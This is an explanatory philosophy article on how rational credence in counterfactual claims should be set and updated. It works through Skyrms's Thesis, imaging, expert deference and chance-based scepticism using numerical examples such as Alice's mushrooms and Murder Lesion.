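# How to update credence in claims about what would have happened had you acted otherwise

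## The question and the basic concepts

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit." People make many such claims about their own choices, usually afterward, and with varying confidence. Philosophers have not settled how that confidence should change with new evidence, a question that involves both the theory of conditionals ("if" sentences) and the theory of probability.

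Yablo (2015), in *Ifs, Ands, and Buts*, retells a case that the philosopher Ernest Adams discussed. Alice has been collecting mushrooms. Boris believes they are poisonous and tells her that she will die if she eats them, so she doesn't eat them. Later the mushrooms turn out to be harmless. "You would have died if you had eaten them" now looks wrong, although nothing has happened to Alice since and her caution was sensible.

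What should her credence in that claim have been before the news, and what should it be after? Presumably it should have risen when Boris spoke and fallen sharply when she learned the truth about the mushrooms. But it is not obvious how much it should have changed each time, or what rule would determine the amounts, because the claim concerns a meal that never took place.

### Credence and conditionalisation

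A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayesians, who model rational belief with the probability calculus, hold that a person's credences ought to obey the axioms of probability. They define the conditional probability of H given E by a ratio:

P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

Conditionalisation turns this into a rule for changing one's mind. Write P₀ for a person's old credences and P₁ for the new ones. If she learns exactly E, then for every claim H,

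P₁(H) = P₀(H | E).

Frank Ramsey gave an early statement of the rule, which Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, sets beside several modern ones.

Suppose Alice starts with a credence of 0.4 that the mushrooms are poisonous. She thinks Boris would warn her with probability 0.9 if they were poisonous and with probability 0.15 if they were harmless. Then her credence that they are poisonous and he warns her is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and her credence that they are harmless and he warns her is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Her total credence that he will warn her is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. When he does, her credence that the mushrooms are poisonous should rise to 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8. If a laboratory later convinces her that they are harmless, it should fall to 0.

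All of these numbers concern the mushrooms, so you need a further principle to get from a credence about the mushrooms to a credence about what eating them would have done.

The word "exactly" in the rule matters, as an example from Rescorla shows. Someone is about to look at a vase in dim light. She gives credence 1/4 to its being blue, 1/4 to green and 1/2 to neither. A claim X has probability 1/2 if the vase is green and 0 otherwise. After looking, she is certain that the vase is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. If she conditionalised on "blue or green", her credence in X would be 1/4, which is too low for someone nearly sure of green. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule weights the old conditional probabilities by her new credences in the three possibilities, which gives 0.495. On Rescorla's account, conditionalisation applies only when the new certainty in E causes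 the whole change in credence. A counterexample to the rule must therefore be a case in which the agent learns E and nothing else.

Boris was wrong, and many statements of conditionalisation assume that E is true. Rescorla argues that the rule should also cover a person who becomes certain of a falsehood, since nearly every source of evidence can mislead. But if Alice trusts Boris so completely that she conditionalises on "the mushrooms are poisonous", her credence that they are harmless becomes 0, and when the laboratory reports, the ratio has a zero in the denominator. Conditionalising can never lower a credence of 1. She does better to treat her evidence as "Boris said that they are poisonous", as in the calculation above.

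### Chance

Alice's 0.8 measured her confidence, whereas chance is the objective probability of an event at a time, whatever anyone thinks about it. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, illustrates the difference with ordinary remarks about the past. We can say that an outcome was probable although nobody realised it, and we can discuss the dinosaurs' chances of survival although nobody was around then to have credences. An investor who has lost her money to a swindler says that she thought she was very likely to make a fortune, not that she was.

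Chances also change over time. The chance that a patient will survive an operation on Friday may be high on Monday, lower on Tuesday and high again on Wednesday. Once an event has failed to occur, the chance that it occurred is 0. So after Alice has walked away from the mushrooms, the ratio formula gives no present chance of her dying given that she ate them. We have to use the chance at an earlier time, when she might still have eaten them, as Skyrms's Thesis, a proposal for tying credence in a counterfactual to chance, usually does.

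### Indicative and counterfactual

Boris's warning was an indicative conditional, a claim about what is in fact true, or will be, if something else is true. The standard example of how indicatives differ from counterfactuals is a pair of sentences about President Kennedy's murder. The indicative is "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", and the counterfactual is "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

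Anyone who knows that somebody killed Kennedy accepts the sentence with "did", but most people who think Oswald acted alone reject the one with "would have". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out that Adams's 1970 pair was about whether Kennedy would be alive, or is alive, if Oswald didn't shoot him. Adams called such sentences justified or unjustified because he denied that conditionals are true or false. A → C stands for the indicative and A □→ C for the counterfactual, where A is the antecedent (the "if" part) and C is the consequent.

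Edgington explains the contrast by a shift in point of view. The indicative reflects how confident one is now that someone else killed Kennedy, supposing Oswald did not. The counterfactual reflects how likely one judges it was in 1963 that someone else would do so if Oswald did not. She adds that one can also be more confident of the counterfactual than of the indicative. For example, one can be sure that without Oswald nobody would have killed Kennedy, but not at all sure that if Oswald didn't kill him, nobody did. This counts against theories on which the counterfactual is a logically stronger version of the indicative, since they can explain differences in only one direction.

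The term "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent may be true. For example, a doctor can support the claim that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing.

Indicatives can depend on the facts and not only on a speaker's information, though some do so more than others. Hindsight can therefore overturn an indicative as well as a counterfactual. Yablo observes that once the mushrooms prove harmless, Boris's original indicative seems wrong, as does the counterfactual. He also gives an example, from Robert Stalnaker, of an indicative that rests on information alone. An oracle reveals that the sentences on a whiteboard are either all true or all false, and two of them are "Goats eat cans" and "Fish never sleep". One may then conclude that if goats eat cans, fish never sleep, even though goats have no effect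 on fish.

### When a counterfactual is true

Conditionalisation moves credence among claims that can be true or false, so to apply it to A □→ C, it helps to know what makes A □→ C true. Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes as arguably the most popular among philosophers. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Roughly, A □→ C is true when C holds in the closest world, or worlds, where A holds. Stalnaker assumes that there is always exactly one closest A-world. Lewis allows ties, and requires C to hold in all the tied worlds. He also allows endless sequences of ever closer A-worlds, so his full condition (for any possible A) is that some world where A and C both hold is closer than every world where A holds and C doesn't.

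Lewis at first took closeness to be overall similarity. Kit Fine objected with an example in which Richard Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles but never presses it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch resembles the actual world far more than a world in ruins does. In 1979 Lewis replied by ranking the criteria for closeness. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature comes first, then matching the actual facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing. In practice, the closest worlds share actual history until shortly before A, A comes about through some inconspicuous departure from that history, and events then follow the laws.

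In Alice's case, this means keeping the mushrooms' actual chemistry, supposing that she decides to eat them, and letting digestion take its course. She lives. On this account, "if she ate them, she would die" was already false when Boris gave his warning, so if Alice was confident of it, her confidence was reasonable but the claim was false. That fits the common verdict on the case.

Stalnaker and Lewis both accept centering, the principle that every world is closer to itself than any other world is. So if A is actually true, the closest A-world is the actual one, and A □→ C is true exactly when C is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* supports centering with an example. A friend tells you that if you were to bet on heads, you would win. You bet, the coin lands heads, and the friend claims to have been right, which seems fair. But it sounds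 odd to reason that a fair coin landed heads and therefore, if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads. Stalnaker and Lewis attribute this oddity to how people use such sentences in conversation. Jonathan Bennett preferred a weaker principle, on which other worlds may tie with the actual one for closest.

Stalnaker and Lewis disagree over conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A □→ C or A □→ not-C is always true (when A is possible). The principle follows from Stalnaker's assumption that there is a single closest A-world, since C either holds or fails in that world. Lewis rejected it, using W. V. Quine's example of the composers Bizet and Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or Verdi French? Neither answer seems true. A fair coin that nobody tosses is a simpler example. Worlds where it lands heads are no closer than worlds where it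 lands tails, so on Lewis's account "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is false, and so is the same sentence with "tails". Stalnaker replies that closeness is vague. On each way of making it precise, one of the two sentences is true, but it is indeterminate which.

People's credences about the coin, however, support conditional excluded middle. Most people give a credence of 50% to the claim that the coin would have landed heads and 50% to the claim that it would have landed tails. The two claims cannot both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as conditional excluded middle implies. Someone who accepted Lewis's account and knew that the coin was fair and untossed would have to give each claim a credence of 0.

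Edgington uses a medical example to show how widely this problem applies. A doctor is about 90% sure that a patient will be cured if he has an operation. He declines it, and the doctor, with no further information, thinks he would very likely have been cured. But she also knows that the operation fails in some of the relevant worlds, so on Lewis's account she should be certain that the counterfactual is false. A defender of the account can put the probability in the consequent and say that if the patient had had the operation, there would have been a 90% chance of a cure. Edgington answers that the doctor need not believe this either, because the chance need not be 90% in every relevant world. It may have been very low for some ways the operation might have gone.

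Edgington herself concludes that counterfactuals are not true or false at all. On her view, to be 90% confident in one is to be 90% confident in its consequent under a supposition. If so, conditionalisation does not apply directly to counterfactuals. Siding with Stalnaker avoids denying that counterfactuals can be true or false, but his view then needs an account of how confident to be in a claim that is almost certainly indeterminate, and Edgington thinks all attempts at one have run into difficulties. Lewis's truth conditions do worst here because they leave hardly any room for middling credences in such cases.

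### The act not taken

If Alice had eaten the mushrooms, she would have lived or died, and by centering, either outcome would have settled what would happen if she ate them. Because she did not eat them, she can never observe that outcome, and can update her credence only on evidence about other things.

Sometimes such evidence is easy to find. In one of Edgington's examples, someone warns you that you will get a shock if you touch a wire. You don't touch it, and he then tests the circuit. Depending on the reading, he either repeats that you would have got a shock or admits that the power must be off and he was wrong. Testing the mushrooms in a laboratory provides the same kind of evidence. In both cases a standing fact, current in the wire or poison in the mushroom, largely determines what the act would have led to.

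Other evidence concerns events after the choice. Edgington describes a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. She says that if she had caught her plane, she would be halfway to Paris by now. The mechanic, who has been listening to the radio, tells her that the plane crashed and she would be dead. Her absence did nothing to cause the crash, which was an accident. Before take-off, the chance that she would die if she took that flight was tiny, yet the mechanic seems to be right. Sidney Morgenbesser's coin example has the same structure. You decline to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and it seems you would have won if you had bet. Lewis's 1979 ranking gives little or no weight to particular facts of this kind, and he admitted he did not know what to make of such cases.

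No instrument reading or radio report gives evidence about how the untossed coin would have landed, so the credence stays at 0.5 unless one learns that the coin was biased.

Alice therefore needs a starting credence in the counterfactual, a way to revise it given her refusal and later events, a way to update on learning that a counterfactual is true, and a response to the cases where conditionalising seems to go wrong. Without these, no one can work out which credence should guide a choice, whether the choice is Alice's or that of an automated system scoring actions it did not take.

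## Setting the credence before any new evidence

After Boris's warning, Alice has a credence of 0.8 that the mushrooms are poisonous. She still needs to turn that into a credence in "if I had eaten them, I would have died". Philosophers have proposed several rules for doing this. The rules give the same answer in simple cases, so much of the argument is about unusual cases.

### Skyrms's Thesis

In 1980 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that credence in a counterfactual should follow the chance that its consequent had, given its antecedent, at a suitable time, usually in the past. Few people know such chances for certain, so the rule averages over the values they might have had:

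P(A □→ C) = Σ x · P(ch(C | A) = x).

To find the expected chance, you multiply each possible value of the chance by your credence that it had that value, and then add up the products.

If you decide not to enter a lottery with 100 tickets, for example, your credence that you would have won with a ticket should be 0.01. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, also works through a case where the chance is unknown. Nobody flips a certain coin at noon. You are sure that its chance of landing heads was either 30% or 60%, and you find the two equally likely. Your credence that it would have landed heads if someone had flipped it should then be

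0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

You know that the chance was not 45%, but 0.45 is still the sensible credence.

Adams and Edgington both considered and rejected a seemingly simpler rule, which leaves chance out and uses your own conditional credence from before the choice. The rule fits an example of Edgington's, in which someone thinks "if I leave before noon, I will be on time for the doctor". She gets distracted, doesn't leave, and later thinks that if she had left before noon, she would have been on time. Her confidence carries over from the first thought to the second. In *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, Bradley (2021) uses a story about an investor to show a fault in the rule.

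Jim almost never loses money. He is deciding whether to buy ostrich-farming futures, which you think are a bubble. You accept "if Jim invests, he will make a lot of money", because his investing would be a sign that you had misjudged the market. You also accept "if Jim were to invest, he would lose money", because his investing would not improve the market. Once the moment has passed and you have heard nothing more, you should still think he would have lost money if he had invested.

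Suppose, for example, that you give credence 0.09 to a sound market in which Jim invests, 0.01 to a bubble in which he invests, 0.11 to a sound market in which he stays out, and 0.79 to a bubble in which he stays out. An investment pays off exactly when the market is sound. Your credence that he profits, conditional on his investing, is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. Under Skyrms's Thesis, you instead use the chance of a profit given an investment, which is 1 in a sound market and 0 in a bubble. Your credence that the market is sound is 0.09 + 0.11 = 0.2, so your credence that he would profit if he invested should also be 0.2.

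Bradley (2016), in *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals*, derives Skyrms's Thesis from more general principles. He starts from the Ramsey Test, on which credence in a conditional equals credence in its consequent, C, on the supposition of its antecedent, A. He says the supposition should be interventional for a counterfactual, meaning that you imagine something from outside made A true and leave your credences about A's causes unchanged. P(C // A) denotes credence in C on this kind of supposition.

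The next step is to divide the possibilities into chance hypotheses, each of which fixes the chance of C given A. Suppose that the chance of lung cancer given smoking is 60%. Bradley argues that this figure holds whether or not you smoke, since it already includes the effect of smoking. So within each hypothesis, your credence in C on the supposition of A should equal the chance that the hypothesis assigns to C given A. Averaging over the hypotheses H gives

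P(C // A) = Σ P(H // A) · ch_H(C | A).

The weights in this formula are still credences on the supposition of A. To reach Skyrms's Thesis, Bradley also needs Chance Independence, the premise that supposing A doesn't change the weights. If you instead suppose A as evidence, the weights become P(H | A), and the formula yields your ordinary conditional credence, which suits the indicative. In Jim's case, the two calculations differ only in their weights, with the sound-market hypothesis getting 0.2 for the counterfactual and 0.9 for the indicative.

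Bradley doubts that Chance Independence always holds. He suggests that if genetic influences on lung cancer are correlated with smoking, supposing that someone smokes might change our credences in the chance hypotheses. This is hard to reconcile with his account of interventional supposition, which doesn't change credences about the causes of smoking. His exception seems to hold only if an outside intervention that made the person smoke would still be evidence about their genes.

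Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, also argue that conditional chance is a norm for counterfactual supposition. They take this kind of supposition to be central to rational choice and to testing hypotheses.

The thesis still needs limits. In *Subjunctive conditional probability*, Schwarz (2018) reports that Skyrms in 1984 restricted it to credences that had not yet absorbed any information about the world. Schwarz adds that one might hope it also holds for people who have such information but no "inadmissible" evidence, which is roughly evidence about the outcome of a chance process that goes beyond its chance. Most people considering an act they did not take are in that position, because the process they wonder about never ran.

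Dorr (2024) restricts the antecedent in a closely related principle, that the chance of A □→ C equals the chance of C given A. He shows that this principle cannot hold in general when the antecedent itself contains a counterfactual, as in "if either A were true, or C would be true if A were". He therefore limits it to "vanilla" antecedents, roughly those that ordinary sentences without conditionals can express. Schultheis proves that Skyrms's Thesis conflicts with conditionalisation and therefore replaces the thesis, but the conflict doesn't affect the calculation of a starting credence in cases like the coin.

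### Imaging

Imaging starts from possible worlds. In the simple version, which David Lewis presented in 1976, each world w has a single closest world where A holds. To suppose A, you move all of w's probability to that world:

P(C // A) = the sum of P(w) over every world w whose closest A-world is a C-world.

Centering means that a world where A already holds keeps its probability. If Jim stays out in a world, the closest world where he invests has the same market conditions. The table compares conditionalising on his investing with imaging on it.

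| World | Credence now | Conditional on investing | Imaged on investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, sound market | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Invests, bubble | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Stays out, sound market | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays out, bubble | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |

Conditionalising discards the worlds where Jim stays out and scales up your credences in the other two in proportion. Imaging instead moves the 0.9 credence from the worlds where he stays out to the other two, adding 0.11 to the one with a sound market and 0.79 to the one with a bubble. This preserves your opinion of the market, which the counterfactual seems to require.

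The simple version has trouble with chance. It assumes a single closest A-world, as Stalnaker does, so the facts of the actual world settle how an untossed fair coin would have landed. Schwarz finds this implausible, since even someone who knew the whole physical history of the universe and all its laws could not tell. Peter Gärdenfors removed the difficulty in 1982 by letting the probability of one world spread over several:

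P(C // A) = Σ P(w) · i_w(C | A),

where i_w(C | A) is the share of w's probability that goes to worlds where C holds. For the coin, half goes to a heads world and half to a tails world, which gives the usual credence of 0.5.

This formula doesn't determine the shares, and one could choose them to produce almost any answer. In the blog post *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, Schwarz calls the imaging analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". To get predictions from it, you have to specify which worlds are close. The obvious choice is to use Lewis's 1979 ranking, which favours worlds that share actual history until shortly before A, and to divide the probability according to chance where the ranking leaves several worlds.

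Berto and Özgün (2024), in *The method of thought experiments*, use imaging to explain when people find a counterfactual acceptable. They require the consequent to be on the antecedent's topic as well as highly probable under the supposition. Imaging gives "if Alice had eaten the mushrooms, seven would have been a prime number" a credence of 1, and the topic requirement would explain why it still sounds wrong.

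### Deferring to an expert

Bradley's 2021 paper proposes a different rule, which relies on an imaginary expert. She reasons faultlessly and knows, at each time, everything that it is physically possible to know then. This includes most facts about the past, but not how a chance process will come out. She has to infer the laws of nature from what she knows. You don't know her credences, so you average over the credence functions π that she might have:

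P(A □→ C) = Σ P(Ex = π) · π(C | A).

Here "Ex = π" means that the expert's credences are given by π. The formula uses her ordinary conditional credence, even though your own conditional credence gave the wrong answer about Jim. This works because she already knows the state of the market. She would learn nothing about it from Jim's decision, so supposing that he invests has the same effect whether she treats it as evidence or as an intervention. Her conditional credence in a profit is 1 if the market is sound and 0 if it is a bubble. Your credences in those two states are 0.2 and 0.8, so the weighted average is 0.2.

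How far this rule departs from Skyrms's Thesis depends on what chances are. In his 2016 paper, Bradley treats them as the judgements of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant physical dispositions and frequencies but not the outcomes. He argues for this with an example of five tosses of a fair coin. Given that the first four land heads, and that exactly four of the five do, the chance of heads on the fifth must be 0. But the coin's physical disposition to land heads has not changed, so anyone who identifies chance with that disposition has to say the chance is one half. If chances are expert judgements, the two rules should usually agree before a chance process runs. They differ afterward, because Bradley's later expert takes account of the outcome.

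Bradley admits that his description of that later expert leaves open what exactly she could know at a given time and what she should infer from it. She will also often know that A is false, and then the ratio formula leaves her credence conditional on A undefined. Bradley answers that other treatments of probability allow conditions with probability zero. In Jim's case, though, the value is easy to find, because the market would have done the same whether or not he invested.

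### Other kinds of chance

Schulz (2017), in *Counterfactuals and Probability*, argues that we often cannot know what would have happened but can usually judge how likely it was. The rule he endorses resembles Lewis's Principal Principle, on which someone who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no inadmissible evidence, should have credence x in the event. For counterfactuals, however, Schulz uses a separate quantity, counterfactual chance, in place of physical chance. If you are unsure what the counterfactual chance is, you again take an average:

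P(A □→ C) = Σ x · P(the counterfactual chance of C under A = x).

Counterfactual chance need not have all the properties of physical chance, so Schulz has more options when the two seem to conflict. But he must then explain what counterfactual chance is and why credence should follow it. Schultheis uses one chance function for both, because she wants to derive her principle about counterfactuals from the Principal Principle.

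Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, defends what he calls the counterfactual chance thesis. The probability of A □→ C, he holds, equals the chance of C under the counterfactual supposition of A. For someone unsure of the chances, this becomes

P(A □→ C) = Σ x · P(ch(C // A) = x).

This formula differs from Skyrms's only in the double stroke, which marks counterfactual supposition instead of conditioning. Santorio thinks Skyrms's Thesis wrongly identifies conditional chances with hypothetical chances, the chances there would be if A were true.

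*Subjunctive credence and statistical chance*, another post on Schwarz's blog, gives an example of how a conditional chance could differ from the credence in a counterfactual. Most buyers of a certain magazine are women, so there is a high statistical chance that someone is a woman given that they buy it. But a man in the shop would not be a woman if he bought a copy. The conditional chance is based on buyers in general, while the counterfactual is about this man buying something different.

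The post denies that such statistical figures are chances in the relevant sense, which could save Skyrms's Thesis. But many who like the thesis, including Skyrms, want it to cover the higher-level probabilities of statistical mechanics as well as those of fundamental physics, and the former look statistical too. Replacing conditional chance with hypothetical chance avoids the problem without deciding which probabilities count as chances. It still requires an independent account of hypothetical chance, because the rule would give no guidance if the only way to find the chance of C under the supposition of A were to ask how likely A □→ C is.

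### Where the rules agree and where they differ

In Jim's case, Skyrms's Thesis, imaging, Bradley's rule and Santorio's all give 0.2, which reflects connections between the rules. Schwarz shows that the expected-chance rule is a special case of generalised imaging, in which the share of a world's probability that goes to C equals the chance of C given A in that world. Skyrms (2013), in *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals*, likewise found that methods based on conditional probability and on selecting worlds are alternative ways to calculate the same quantity.

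Schwarz also describes a case where they differ. You can toss a fair coin. You win one unit of value if it lands heads, lose one if it lands tails, and win or lose nothing if you don't toss it. You are confident that you will toss it, and you have good reason to expect heads, perhaps because you can control your toss very finely. In a model with three worlds, you give credence 0.6 to tossing and getting heads, 0.2 to tossing and getting tails, and 0.2 to not tossing.

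The chance of heads given a toss is one half, so Skyrms's Thesis gives a credence of 0.5 that the coin would land heads if you tossed it. Imaging keeps your 0.6 credence in tossing and getting heads and your 0.2 in tossing and getting tails, then splits the 0.2 for not tossing evenly between heads and tails, which gives 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for heads. Your ordinary conditional credence in heads given a toss is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. With a credence of 0.5, tossing has an expected value of 0, the same as not tossing. Schwarz concludes that you should toss, so the credence ought to be above one half.

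Skyrms's Thesis fails here because you have evidence about the outcome beyond its chance, and the restriction to admissible evidence rules out such evidence. Imaging does better only because most of your credence is in worlds where you toss. It still relies on chance for the world where you don't, and Schwarz concludes that it has the same underlying problem. The difference doesn't affect people who lack special evidence about the outcome.

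### Antecedents with no chance

If A had no chance of happening, the ratio formula leaves the chance of C given A undefined. The clearest cases are those where A would break a law of nature, as in "if this signal had outrun light, it would have arrived earlier". Schultheis mentions two ways to handle them. One is to use Popper functions, which treat conditional probability as basic, so it can have a value even when the condition has probability zero. The other is to use a hypothetical probability function that gives A some positive probability and matches the chances wherever they exist.

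In more ordinary cases, A may be too vague to have a physical chance. Was there a chance in 1599 that Marlowe wrote *Hamlet*, given that Shakespeare didn't? Schwarz thinks there probably wasn't. A rule from decision theory, the study of rational choice, fills the gap with your own credences. You divide the possibilities into hypotheses K about how outcomes depend on acts, and calculate

P(C // A) = Σ P(K) · P(C | A & K).

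For Jim, the hypotheses are that the market is sound and that it is a bubble, and the answer is again 0.2. The hypotheses have to distinguish every factor that affects the outcome independently of the act. If you treat the sound market and the bubble as one hypothesis, the formula reduces to your ordinary conditional credence, which is 0.9.

### Scepticism about ordinary counterfactuals

Each of these rules allows middling credences in counterfactuals about coins and lotteries. Alan Hajek's view leaves much less room for them. It is natural to think, Hajek (2014) observes, that the probability of a conditional depends on its truth conditions, as the probability of an "and" sentence does. Hajek (2025), in *A Chancy Theory of Counterfactuals*, proposes that A □→ C is true if and only if the chance of C given A equals 1 shortly, but not too shortly, beforehand. On this view the right credence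 is

P(A □→ C) = P(ch(C | A) = 1).

Physics seems to leave almost any ordinary outcome a tiny chance of not happening. If Alice had let go of her basket, there would have been a tiny chance that it would not fall. If a counterfactual is true only when its outcome would have been certain, "it would have fallen" is false, and so are most of the counterfactuals that people assert. Someone who accepts all this should have a credence close to 0 in nearly all of them.

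Hajek's condition and Skyrms's Thesis can give very different credences. For the coin with a 30% or 60% chance of heads, Hajek's condition gives 0 and Skyrms's Thesis gives 0.45. Bradley's 2016 paper describes a coin that is equally likely to be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. For heads, Skyrms's Thesis gives (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5, while Hajek's condition gives 1/3, the credence that the coin has two heads.

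Sarah Moss and others reply by appealing to ordinary credences. Someone who didn't enter the 100-ticket lottery is 99% confident that she would have lost if she had entered, and 1% confident that she would have won. A sceptic who knows the chances must give both claims a credence of 0, as on Lewis's account of the untossed coin, and so must treat losing as no more credible than winning. Edgington regards uncertain conditional judgements as the strongest evidence for treating conditionals in terms of supposition rather than truth.

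Leitgeb (2012) offers a less demanding chance-based standard, which requires only a very high conditional chance. By this standard, many ordinary counterfactuals are true or approximately true, including the claim about the basket. The claim about the fair coin still does not meet it, because a chance of one half is not very high.

The sceptic can dispute what the ordinary credences are about. On a theory that Lewis proposed and the linguist Angelika Kratzer defended, the "if" clause in "it is 99% likely that if she had entered, she would have lost" restricts what "likely" applies to. The sentence then gives the probability of losing on the supposition that she entered, not the probability of a conditional. Schwarz thinks this plausibly undermines the evidence from such sentences, and if he is right, Moss's data do not refute the sceptic. But the sceptic then accepts that 0.99 is the right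 credence for losing on that supposition, and the rules above are ways to calculate such credences. Skyrms called the number an assertability value, because he had come to doubt that conditionals have truth values.

### Working out a starting credence

For everyday cases, Skyrms's Thesis yields a short procedure. Alice can use it for "if I had eaten the mushrooms, I would have died".

1. Name the time. For Alice it is just before she refused. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, suggests going back to a time when the antecedent had a reasonable probability of coming about. Going back too far can mislead. On Monday there may be a high chance of a storm on Wednesday given that the barometer falls on Tuesday, because low pressure would cause both. If the pressure then stays high, it is wrong to say that there would have been a storm if the barometer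 had fallen through a fault. For an act that still lies in the future, use the present chance.

2. List the chance hypotheses. Suppose that poisonous mushrooms of this kind kill 70% of the people who eat them, and that harmless ones kill nobody. The chance of Alice's dying, given that she ate them, was then either 0.7 or 0.

3. Weight each hypothesis by your credence in it, without treating the supposed act as evidence. Alice gives 0.8 to poisonous and 0.2 to harmless. If she is usually good at spotting poisonous mushrooms, her eating these would have been a sign that they were safe, but that must not change the weights.

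4. Average. Alice's starting credence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56.

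## Updating on what you did and on what happened afterwards

Alice's credence of 0.56 reflects what she knew just before she refused the mushrooms. Afterwards she also knows that she refused, and she may hear news, such as a laboratory result or a report of something that happened in the village that night. If counterfactuals can be true or false, she should conditionalise on all of it. When she conditionalises on her refusal, centering and her existing credences determine her new credence. For later events, she must also judge which of them would still have happened if she had eaten.

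### Your own act as evidence

People's choices often depend on the same things that affect their outcomes, so you can learn something about those things from seeing what you chose. This is compatible with ignoring the act when setting a starting credence, because merely supposing that you act gives you no evidence, while finding out that you have acted may.

Suppose that you do A and learn nothing else. By centering, A □→ C is true exactly when C is, in every world where A holds. The worlds where A and A □→ C are both true are therefore the worlds where A and C are both true, and

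P(A □→ C | A) = P((A □→ C) & A) / P(A) = P(C & A) / P(A) = P(C | A).

After you act, your credence in the counterfactual should equal your earlier credence in the outcome conditional on the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper proved this assuming conditional excluded middle and modus ponens, the rule that A and A □→ C together imply C. Fusco points out in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that the proof needs only centering.

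If you don't do A, the answer comes from the law of total probability, which splits your starting credence into two parts:

P(A □→ C) = P(A) · P(C | A) + P(not-A) · P(A □→ C | not-A).

Solving for the last term gives

P(A □→ C | not-A) = [P(A □→ C) − P(A) · P(C | A)] / P(not-A).

You had all the credences on the right-hand side before you chose. In the example of Jim and his ostrich futures, your credence that he would invest was 0.1, your credence in a profit given that he invested was 0.9, and your starting credence in the counterfactual that he would profit if he invested was 0.2. If he stays out, your credence in the counterfactual should fall to (0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.12, because his caution is further evidence of a bubble. If he invests, it should rise to 0.9.

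The starting credence is a weighted average of the two later ones, so if doing A would raise it, refraining must lower it. The change when you refrain is

[P(A) / P(not-A)] · [P(A □→ C) − P(C | A)].

Someone who was almost certain to refrain therefore learns very little from refraining. That is why Jim's staying out changes your credence by only 0.08, while his investing would change it by 0.7.

If P(A □→ C) equals P(C | A), the second bracket is 0 and neither choice changes your credence in the counterfactual. Dorr (2024), in *Some theses about the chances of counterfactuals*, traces this result to Stalnaker. Fusco's example of a student who can either study or go to a party the night before a test could be a case of this kind. Suppose studying is correlated with passing only because it helps. If her credence in passing given that she studies is 0.9, her credence that she would pass if she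 studied is also 0.9, and it stays there whether she studies or goes to the party. It would change if, say, she tended to study only when she expected a hard test.

The formula for refraining also limits the starting credence. Its result has to lie between 0 and 1, which requires

P(A & C) ≤ P(A □→ C) ≤ 1 − P(A & not-C).

These bounds apply to Schwarz's case of a person who expects to toss a fair coin and get heads. She gives 0.6 to a toss that lands heads and 0.2 to one that lands tails, so her credence that the coin would land heads if she tossed it must be between 0.6 and 0.8. Skyrms's Thesis gives 0.5, which is too low. If she started at 0.5 and then didn't toss, her new credence would have to be (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.2 = −0.5, which is impossible. So anyone who accepts centering has a reason to reject 0.5 here, whatever they think about whether she should toss. Imaging gives 0.7, which is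 within the bounds, and if she doesn't toss, this becomes 0.5, the chance of heads.

### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan's 2007 example Murder Lesion shows how much an act can change a credence. In Fusco's version, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred, a loathsome dictator, and wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion makes people murderous and also spoils their aim. Mary is fairly confident that her aim is good, and she doesn't much expect to shoot.

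Suppose, for example, that Mary gives credence 0.2 to having the lesion. She would shoot with probability 0.8 if she has it and 0.05 if she doesn't. A shot would hit with probability 0.1 if she has the lesion and 0.9 if she doesn't.

| Possibility | Beforehand | After shooting | After refraining | Chance of a hit if she shoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, shoots | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lesion, refrains | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
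| No lesion, shoots | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.9 |
| No lesion, refrains | 0.76 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| **Credence that she would hit** | **0.74** | **0.26** | **0.86** | |

Before she acts, her credence that she would hit Alfred if she shot is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. Her credence that she will shoot is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, where the 0.16 comes from the possibility that she has the lesion. If she shoots, her credence in the lesion rises to 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, and her credence that the shot hits drops to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If she refrains, her credence in the lesion falls to 0.05, and her credence that she would have hit rises to 0.86. The general formula gives the same value, (0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26) / 0.8 = 0.86. Decision theorists dispute which of these credences should guide her choice.

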